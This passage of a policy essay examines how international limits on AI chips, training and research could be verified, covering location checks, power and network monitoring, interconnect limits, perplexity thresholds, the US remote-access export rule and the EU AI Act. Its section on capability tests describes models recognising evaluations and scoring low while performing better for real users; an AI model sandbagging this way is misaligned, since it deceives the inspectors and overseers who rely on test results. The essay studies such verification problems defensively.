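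Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia had already said something similar in public. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that the company acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location. The same article quotes a former Intel engineer who thinks Nvidia would need only a modest software update. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100 chips. It accuses the trade associations of circular reasoning because they want proof that the system works worldwide before anyone has to deploy it.

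Both sides have a point, because they set different standards. The prototypes and Nvidia's tool are good evidence that a chip can report its rough location when its owner cooperates, but they don't show that the system would withstand an owner who extracts keys or takes over servers. For export controls, a system that catches some smugglers and raises costs for the rest may be worth having. The system would need more testing against determined cheats before other governments could rely on a territorial ban for their security.

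Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would check the licence before the chip could connect. Under a territorial ban, this could make smuggled chips much less useful inside the forbidden area. It would also give whoever issued the licences power over data centres in other countries. A host state might accept that power more readily if a joint body held it than if the United States held it alone.

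## Can permitted AI work be told from forbidden work on the same chips?

Outsiders can't tell from a chip's location whether it is training a model or running one. To find out, they need to check what a known chip is doing, which is called use verification. With enough access to the machines, inspectors could probably rule out a very large training run. Smaller runs would be much harder to rule out, and no test can yet prove that a model lacks a forbidden capability.

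### Why some technologies are hard to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied why governments manage to limit some weapons but not others. They emphasise how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and the technology's integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to come closer to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, inspectors who come that close will see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

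Long-range rockets show how much the first feature matters. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military, the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

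Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to have the worst combination of traits for arms control, with military and civilian uses that look alike and are almost everywhere. Nearly all past attempts to limit weapons with those traits failed. But Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 types of weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors, so applying their finding to AI chips is an extrapolation.

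In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies their ideas to AI computing and reaches a more mixed conclusion. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation, which makes it easier to observe than a fermenter that could be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. But the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Someone checking its training runs could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

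A territorial ban should reduce this second problem, because an operator could move its secret work out of the territory and leave only commercial machines for inspectors to see, which it could not do under a worldwide agreement. Telling training from inference is equally hard under either agreement, although the history of rockets suggests that it would help to make the permitted machines physically different from the forbidden ones.

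### Five methods and the access they need

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of known chips into two questions: whether the declared work happened as the operator says, and whether the chips also did work that the operator left out. Five of the methods they discuss apply directly to a data centre.

| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Which software and model the chip ran | Chips with trustworthy security hardware, and their logs | Basic versions are common; none is ready to withstand a hostile state |
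| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices on the cables that both sides have examined | Needs suitable taps and better analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Sensors in the data centre, protected against tampering | Ordinary meters exist; sensors that a treaty could rely on do not |
| Re-running a sample of work | Whether the declared program and data give the declared result | The code, model and data, inside a cluster that both sides trust | Needs trusted clusters and defences against faked records |
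| Staff interviews | Contradictions and undeclared projects | Engineers and managers | Could start now, but some people lie well |

The first method builds on ordinary cybersecurity. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential Computing runs a program in a protected area and can produce a signed statement of what ran there. A government that relied on such statements would have to trust the chip's supplier, who might have left a way to forge them. Some existing chips may be too insecure for this purpose, and their owners would have to replace them.

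A meter that counted operations would be the most direct check on a limit set in FLOP. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the firmware, the chip's built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a sturdier design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would use up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent.

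The obstacle is time. The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, then another four years until enough chips have them. If work began now, a treaty could first rely on these meters between 2032 and 2034.

Equipment outside the chip could be ready sooner. One proposal places a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that owners could add it to chips they already have.

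### Checking a site that declares only inference

Suppose a company in the Area, the territory covered by the model clause, has 1,024 H100s and declares that it uses them only to run a finished model for customers. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second per chip, the site could reach the clause's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 28 days. The inspectors know where the chips are and have permission to attach equipment.

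They start with the network. When many chips train one model, each group usually works on different data, calculates corrections to the weights and exchanges them with the other groups. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, each exchange involves about 200 gigabytes. By comparison, a group that answers customers at 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second sends out less than a megabyte per second. Repeated bursts of hundreds of gigabytes between groups would therefore contradict the company's declaration.

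Electricity use is another possible sign of training. Training tends to keep power use high and steady for weeks, while the power used to answer users rises and falls with demand during the day. This is weak evidence at best, since a popular service may be busy all night and a cheat could vary the load on purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using power, network and chip measurements identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work. Even if it wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of honest jobs, a site running 1,000 honest jobs a month would produce 50 false alarms.

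Power readings are more useful for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much energy the declared work should have used and compare this with the meter reading. If the declared work accounts for only 70 per cent of the energy, the equivalent of about 300 chips may have been doing something else. In a month those chips could perform 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, three times the clause's limit on further training of an existing model.

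Finally, the inspectors test the company's records. The company logs its work and commits to the log in advance with a digital fingerprint, so it cannot rewrite the entries later. The inspectors choose entries at random and run the same inputs through the same model on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the outputs match, the declared work is probably real. The match need not be exact, because small differences in the order of calculations can change a model's answer. Baker and colleagues list controlling this variation among the technical problems to solve.

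The power and re-running checks are much stronger together. Re-running catches a company that invents inference records to hide training, but not one that leaves the training out of the log. The power meter can reveal that omission because the unlogged training used electricity.

The lower the limit, the more closely the inspectors have to look. In a year the site could perform 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> would take up about 8 per cent of that capacity. If the company had invented records for all the hidden work, 36 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. Further training of 10<sup>23</sup> would take up only 0.8 per cent, so the inspectors would need about 370 samples for the same chance. They would also have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI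 Compute* found no published figures on how often power readings falsely suggest training, so nobody can promise that precision yet.

A company could also cheat by using chips across the border to answer its customers and logging the answers as work done in the Area. The sampled answers would be correct, and the power reading would look normal because the local chips were busy training. To detect this, inspectors would depend on taps between individual chips or on an employee who reported it.

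The definition of training has a gap too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts is inference. A company could generate them in the Area, send them abroad and adjust the weights there, and its declaration would pass every check. The model clause would need to specify whether this counts as training in the Area.

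### Physical limits and promises

The 1990 exception for dual-capable aircraft set conditions on both their equipment and their designation. For AI, the equipment condition could be a limit on the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers, but it would be too slow to efficiently carry the corrections needed for training across several groups. Inspectors could check the arrangement without seeing any of the owner's code.

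One 200-gigabyte exchange would take 44 hours over an outside link of 10 megabits per second, but four seconds over a 400-gigabit link. The slow link would also inconvenience honest owners, because loading a new one-terabyte model would take nine days and services that produce video would need more capacity. Inspectors might therefore have to supervise a faster connection when the owner updates a model. A thief would also need nine days to copy the weights out, which might make the limit more attractive to companies.

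The size of the group matters as much as the speed of the link, because each group can still train by itself.

| Chips with fast links to one another | Time to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (limit on further training) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (limit on training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3 days | 28 days |
| 128 | 23 days | 7 months |
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years |

Groups of 128 chips would therefore be too large for the limits in the model clause. Groups of 16 would work much better and could each still hold a one-terabyte model in memory. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. If they could compress the corrections a hundredfold, the 44-hour exchange would take 27 minutes, and training across many small groups might become practical.

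Physical limits also take longer to undo than a designation. The times below are rough estimates for the site with 1,024 chips, not measurements.

| Restriction | How the owner would undo it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Designation for inference | Load training software | Minutes to hours |
| Speed limit set in the network software | Change the settings | Minutes |
| Fast cables and network cards removed | Reinstall them | About two days with parts at hand; weeks or months if the owner has to order them |
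| Chips that can only run finished models | Replace the chips | Months |

The two-day estimate assumes four technicians who need ten minutes per chip. Seals and cameras could alert inspectors when the work starts. With a designation alone, the only warning might be a change in network traffic or power use.

Inspectors have to respond before the forbidden training ends. Daley points out that a system that detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. At the example site, monthly visits might interrupt a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They would usually miss further training of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, since the owner could restore the cables, train for three days and remove them before the next visit. The site would need continuous monitoring even with a physical limit.

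Chips that can only run finished models would come closest to the separation between silos and launch pads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes them among the technologies whose development has to start early. If they were available, a host could allow these specialised chips and ban all but a small number of general-purpose AI chips. Inspectors would then need to identify the type of chip instead of monitoring what it does. But the owner could still use the specialised chips to run a dangerous model.

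### Tests for forbidden capabilities

Enforcing a ban on capabilities would require evidence about the model itself. If the parties banned anyone from offering automated hacking in the Area, for example, inspectors would test a company's model offered there on a set of hacking tasks and compare its score with an agreed maximum.

Inspectors would first have to confirm that they had the right model, because a company could submit a weaker one. Confidential Computing might help here too, by letting them run the test in a protected area of a chip and check that the weights matched those in the public service, without being able to copy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects simple versions of this to be available soon, but doubts that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

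A model that breaks into a well-protected practice network plainly has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, since better instructions, more software tools or further training might have led to success. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, there is 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent, but only under the same conditions and if the model was performing as well as it could.

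That last assumption is becoming harder to defend because models are getting better at recognising tests. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers still lack evaluation methods that remain reliable when models can do this.

A model that can recognise a test could score low on it and perform better for real users, whether or not its developer trained it to do so. Inspectors could make this harder by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts in the Area, or by training a copy of the model on the forbidden task to see how quickly it improves. The second method is more thorough, but the company would have to give inspectors much deeper access.

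Scher, who works at MIRI, suggests a more modest role for model tests. If an agreement limits both compute and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in scores would be a reason to investigate. Scher considers such scores evidence but not proof, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. The method also fails if the developer keeps the new model secret.

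### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Another way to measure a model is by how well it predicts text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a common yardstick for AI companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use.

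For each token in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* the number of tokens. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>,

and the perplexity is e<sup>*L*</sup>. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measures this on its own internal source code, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. Assuming natural logarithms, its perplexity was 2.7, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

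GPT-4 reached a loss of about 0.91. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not pass a limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

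A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit in FLOP because it does not weaken as training methods improve. An equally good model has the same loss however little compute it took to train. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by a researcher at the independent evaluator METR that makes a similar point.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival AI company Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects that a limit based on loss would cover only the first stage of training and not the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also objects that companies would have an incentive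 to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

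Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, so the total of −ln *p*<sub>i</sub> is 990 for both. If one model divides the document into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.99. If the other divides it into 900, its loss per token is 1.10, and it looks worse although it isn't. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

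Inspectors would also need a text that no company had used in training. OpenAI uses its own source code for this, but other companies could not use that code unless OpenAI handed it over, and then they could train on it. A treaty body would have to write or collect its own secret texts and keep replacing them. It would also need access to the version of each model from before reinforcement learning, which companies may never release.

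Even an accurate loss figure would not show whether a model could do a particular forbidden task, such as automated hacking. For a territorial ban, loss would be more useful for deciding which models go on the agreed list. The parties could list every model below a certain loss and add others based on their test results.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so they could check figures that nobody can verify from outside. A host that copied Article 5 would have no such evaluators unless companies in the territory invited them in.

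### Checking limits on research

Better training methods weaken every FLOP threshold. A limit on AI research would address this, but it would be harder to check than a limit on training. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. One ordinary server provides that much, which is half of what the model clause would allow without declaration. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

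Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at scale, so someone who developed a method in secret would eventually want a big cluster to test or use it. Scher therefore recommends checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Software could do most of the checking and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. These checks would not stop a secret project that had enough chips of its own.

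Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures, some long established in other fields. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could place auditors in research companies in the same way. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The people who matter have rare skills, and their number is manageable, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide.

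That advantage may not last. Once AI systems do most AI research, a violator will need chips but few human experts, so inspectors will have fewer people to interview and fewer insiders might report the project. Inspectors could require data centres to scan AI models' work for forbidden research, or to run only approved models. Both measures would work only on chips the inspectors knew about. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem and is unsure how easy research limits would be to verify overall.

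Making the research illegal would deter many people even if checks were imperfect. Scher guesses informally that a ban under an international agreement would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. A ban in a single territory might cause a similar fall there, but much of the work would probably move elsewhere. For example, a researcher in Berlin could take a job in Poland and email the results home.

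## What does a territorial ban achieve when AI can be used from abroad?

A nuclear weapon based outside eastern Germany can still strike targets inside it. The Soviet government accepted this in 1990 because the ban gave it distance, and therefore warning time. The zone is roughly 250 km wide from west to east, so an aircraft flying at 900 km/h needs about 17 minutes to cross it, and an army needs far longer. A message in optical fibre covers the same distance in 1.25 milliseconds. People in Berlin wouldn't notice whether a model was running in their city or in Poland, because the model takes much longer to write an answer than the network takes to send it.

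Distance does almost nothing to stop people from using AI, but a data center's location affects who can enter the building, cut its power or remove its chips.

A border can fail to contain AI in several ways, and the model clause's bans on chips, training and weights would each address those failures differently.

| What happens | Chip ban | Training ban | Weights ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident uses a model or rents chips abroad | No effect | No effect, since any training takes place abroad | No effect unless the resident downloads the weights |
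| A foreign customer uses chips in the territory | Stops it above the threshold | Stops large training runs | Stops only the use of listed models |
| Someone copies model weights into the territory | Limits how many copies can run there | No effect | Forbids it, but outsiders can hardly check |

Territorial bans work best against foreign customers of machines in the host country, because its police can reach the machines no matter where the customers are. They work worst against residents who use AI hosted abroad. The United States has spent several years working on a similar problem with China.

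### Chinese companies and rented chips

American export controls were meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, but until November 2026 they let Chinese companies use the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. The bureau confirmed this view in 2014.

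Chinese companies used the gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. This rental business later grew much larger. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Singapore's Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

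Renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. Location checks could reveal that chips had moved to China, but not that engineers in Beijing were training a model on a chip in Malaysia.

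The matter became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The accusation does not show how much of K3's training used rented chips.

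A few days later, the Bureau's enforcement staff began compiling a list of countries through which smugglers moved chips into China, and another of countries with chips that Chinese firms used remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was still legal.

### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau released its answer, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

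The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. It does not ban renting as such, but it lets the Bureau control a service through the physical goods the service depends on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains most of the details below.

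| Part of the rule | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Customers covered | Companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China |
| Threshold | More than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for such customers, at one data centre or several linked ones |
| Duty to check | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership |
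| Later changes | The rule also applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later gives covered companies access above the threshold |
| Existing services | Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence |
| Exemption | Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| Five further countries | Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are for companies with American headquarters that meet reporting duties |

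TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second per chip, 750 H100s reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 39 days and about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a year. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the threshold and still reach about nine times the model clause's training limit within a year. Under the rule's wording, it could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. The threshold makes more sense for the rule's own aim of stopping Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, which need far more computing power.

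The test is where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Berlin counts as Chinese. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already confirmed in guidance that the same test applies to chip sales, under a requirement from November 2023. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the Bureau considers applications to send Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, but presumes that it will refuse applications to send them to Chinese companies elsewhere. Oddly, a Chinese company might, on paper, have a better chance of a licence for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur.

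American officials can't walk into a data centre in Malaysia, so the main penalty is the loss of future chips. The Bureau also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats are strong while an operator wants the next generation of American chips, but would be weaker if it already had enough chips or could buy Chinese ones.

### Objections to the rule

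The most serious doubt is whether the Bureau has the legal power to police cloud computing. Stanciuc pointed out in August that this was unclear because the Bureau's powers developed around the movement of physical goods. The House of Representatives had tried to settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by August. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the Act would let the Bureau directly regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items.

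Tying the rule to chip shipments avoids part of this problem. The rule's legal basis looks weaker for data centres that received their chips years ago and now have 90 days to get a licence for a service the government had called unregulated. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier projects "contestable".

Others criticised how the government made the rule, which Commerce issued without first asking for comments. The department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented, TechSpot reported. He said it showed that Commerce, which has to enforce the rule, had resisted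 it "to the bitter end".

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the Commerce rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. It is too early to know whether it does, because existing operators still have more than two months to apply for licences and so there is no enforcement record yet.

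### How to check who is using the chips

An access rule needs different evidence from a ban on chips or training. Inspectors have to learn who the customers are, but they may not need to know what the customers are computing. A cloud provider already knows much of this, because it has to send bills. To comply with the American rule, an operator would have to do roughly the following:

1. Identify the company that signs the contract and trace its owners to the ultimate parent.
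2. Find out whether the customer will use the chips itself or resell the capacity.
3. Add up the computing power it provides to all covered companies, including at linked sites.
4. Repeat the checks when a customer's owner or use of the chips changes.

The obvious way to evade a ban is to rent chips through a front company whose address raises no suspicion. The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but under American export law knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and it is inferred when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier that never asks who owns a new customer renting 1,000 chips is therefore taking a legal risk. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, cloud companies will probably need better customer checks and records of individual transactions if that bill becomes law.

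An outside auditor could test the operator's figures without reading any customer's files. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s, and the auditor can match 1,200 of them to contracts with customers whose ownership it has confirmed. The other 800 exceed the threshold of 750, so the operator has to explain them. If the operator claimed those chips were idle, power readings would show whether that was true.

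The auditor could also check every customer that rents at least 50 chips, of which this site can have at most 40. A Chinese company would need at least 16 front companies, each with its own contract and bank account, to rent 750 chips and avoid this check. If it wanted to train one large model on all of them, it would also have to persuade the operator to connect the front companies' chips with fast links, and that request would reveal the scheme to any attentive operator.

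Auditors would struggle more with the exemption for recommendation systems. An online shop could rent 5,000 chips to recommend products and use 1,000 of them to train a language model. Checking the shop's identity would not reveal this, so the operator would again have to verify how the chips are used, which is technically difficult.

The United States has some experience of vetting data centres. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a "validated end user" status, which lets approved operators abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for every shipment. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in August 2026, requires operators to have sound physical, cyber and personnel security, or a credible plan for it, and to be free of ties to certain foreign military and intelligence users. Approved operators have a good reason to cooperate, because they could lose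 the status.

These checks suit large rentals, where an operator has a few hundred customers who sign contracts worth millions, but they suit ordinary chatbot users much less well. Someone who asks a model for help with hacking uses a small fraction of one chip for a few seconds, far below any sensible threshold. To keep residents of a territory from using a model, its provider would have to find out where every user is. It can check network addresses, telephone numbers and payment cards, but a virtual private network makes traffic appear to come from another country, and a friend abroad can lend an account.

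Outsiders could at least test whether a provider was trying to block local users. They could apply for accounts from inside the territory, with and without simple methods of hiding their location, and record how many the provider refused. A provider that accepted local customers who had not hidden their location would be openly breaking the rule.

### Rules that do not depend on where the chips are

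Other governments and companies have chosen different things to regulate, and each choice leaves its own gap.

| Rule | What brings someone under it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial chip ban | Having the chips in the area | Residents can use chips abroad |
| American remote-access rule | Supplying chips that will serve companies from listed countries | Rentals below the threshold |
| EU AI Act | Offering a model on the EU market | Models that nobody offers there |
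| China's draft export controls | Deploying a restricted model abroad | Foreigners' use of the model over a network |
| AI companies' own limits | The user's country or a company's owners | Disguised users, and the company can change its policy |

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company and all its chips are elsewhere. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. For residents who use AI hosted abroad, this is a much better design than a chip ban because it covers the service that reaches them.

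The EU AI Act works against foreign providers because large AI companies want European customers. A provider with no European revenue, staff or assets would have little to lose by ignoring a fine. The Act is also a poor substitute for a training ban, since it generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company could train a very large model in Berlin, use it only for internal research, and have few or no obligations to the Commission.

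China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft covers restricted models that a company deploys overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could thus let people in Berlin use a restricted model online, but might need permission to install it on a server there. The difference matters little to a user in Berlin but a great deal to China, because a foreigner with a copy of the weights can study and modify the model and keep using it after relations worsen. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

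The draft and the American rule are therefore close to opposites. The American rule centres on network access because Washington wants to limit what foreign companies can do with American chips, while Beijing can leave network access unrestricted because it wants to keep its best technology from leaving the country. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide which of these aims to pursue before they drew a boundary.

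AI companies restrict access by country too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restriction to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve. This resembles the headquarters test in the later American rule. Such policies can take effect overnight and apply to single users as well as large customers. But companies set these policies themselves and can drop them if they want the business.

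### Models that anyone can download

All of these rules depend on someone being able to refuse a customer. The company that runs a closed model can close an account. If the developer publishes the weights, people can copy them and run the model on their own chips or on a rented server, and a government has no single provider to regulate or audit. If the United States cut Moonshot off from every rented chip, Moonshot might find it harder to train a successor to Kimi K3, but people who had already downloaded K3 could keep using it.

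An access rule therefore has to work before a model's release. The American government wrote one rule on weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025. It added an export control on the weights of certain advanced models, but only closed ones. The government never enforced the control, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed it. American export law now restricts the rental of chips more than the transfer of weights trained on them.

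A chip ban would still limit the use of open models somewhat. A clinic or a small company could run one for its staff on an undeclared cluster within the model clause's limit. Serving millions of people from inside the territory would require a declared site, but a foreign company could serve them from across the border with the same free weights.

Distillation gets around a weights ban in another way. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, while the strong model's weights stay in their data centre. One million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes of text, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection carries in less than a minute. The copy is usually worse than the original, and its developer still needs chips to train it, but no border guard or network monitor would have a reason to stop the text.

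The provider has the best chance of noticing. A single account that asked a million systematic questions would stand out, but if the developer spread them over 1,000 accounts, each would need only about 33 answers a day for a month, which is similar to a busy office worker's use. The provider would then have to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or similar wording. This is another customer check, and it depends more on the provider's effort than on anything the host territory does.

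### What a ban on chips can still do

A chip ban can't keep a capability away from residents, but it is useful when the concern is who holds the machines.

If a company builds a data centre with 100,000 chips in a country whose government later becomes hostile, that government can send soldiers to occupy the building. It would then have the computing power for as long as the chips worked, and nobody abroad could easily take it back. If the country's residents rent chips abroad instead, the foreign provider can cut off their access in minutes. Other states might therefore want to keep large clusters out of a territory even if they were happy for its residents to rent chips elsewhere. This is the closest parallel in AI to the Soviet concern in 1990 about forces stationed nearby.

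The American rule fits this reasoning in one respect. It is aimed at data centres overseas, and seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips are never exported. American courts can order the operator of a data centre in the United States to hand over records or disconnect the customer.

A ban also puts large-scale training under another country's law, since the work has to move to a country that allows it. This is an improvement if that country has capable inspectors and courts, but makes matters worse if it has neither. The parties would therefore need to consider the places next to the zone as well as the zone itself.

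In June 2026, the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut down access to them, according to a post on Techdirt's *export controls* page. Because the government had authority over the company that ran the models, it did not have to find users or seize chips. A territory without data centres or AI companies lacks that authority. It can block foreign websites, but otherwise has to ask another government or a foreign company for help. A territory that banned chips would therefore give up some of its power over the AI its residents use.

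Switching off a training run is also less final than switching off a finished service, because developers save copies of the model at intervals in case a machine fails. If an operator disconnected a customer on day 30 of a 39-day run, the customer might already have downloaded the copy from day 29 and could finish the training elsewhere. To prevent this, the operator would have to hold back every copy until the run was over and somebody had approved its release. Few commercial customers would accept that unless a law required it.

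For a territory like eastern Germany, the most workable arrangement would combine a ban on large clusters inside the zone with customer checks outside it. The states that host the world's big data centres would require their operators to identify companies from the zone and refuse to rent them chips for training above the agreed limit. Those companies could still rent small amounts of computing power and use finished models. The country containing the zone could enforce the ban alone, but the customer checks would depend on foreign governments and cloud companies.

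## Why would states accept such a ban, and who would answer a breach?

The Soviet Union could accept a nuclear ban without inspectors in 1990 because NATO had little reason to break it and Moscow was getting other things it wanted more. A host state that gave up large AI clusters would usually lose more than NATO did, so it would probably ask for something in return, and the other parties would have more reason to check that it complied.

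### What each side gained in 1990

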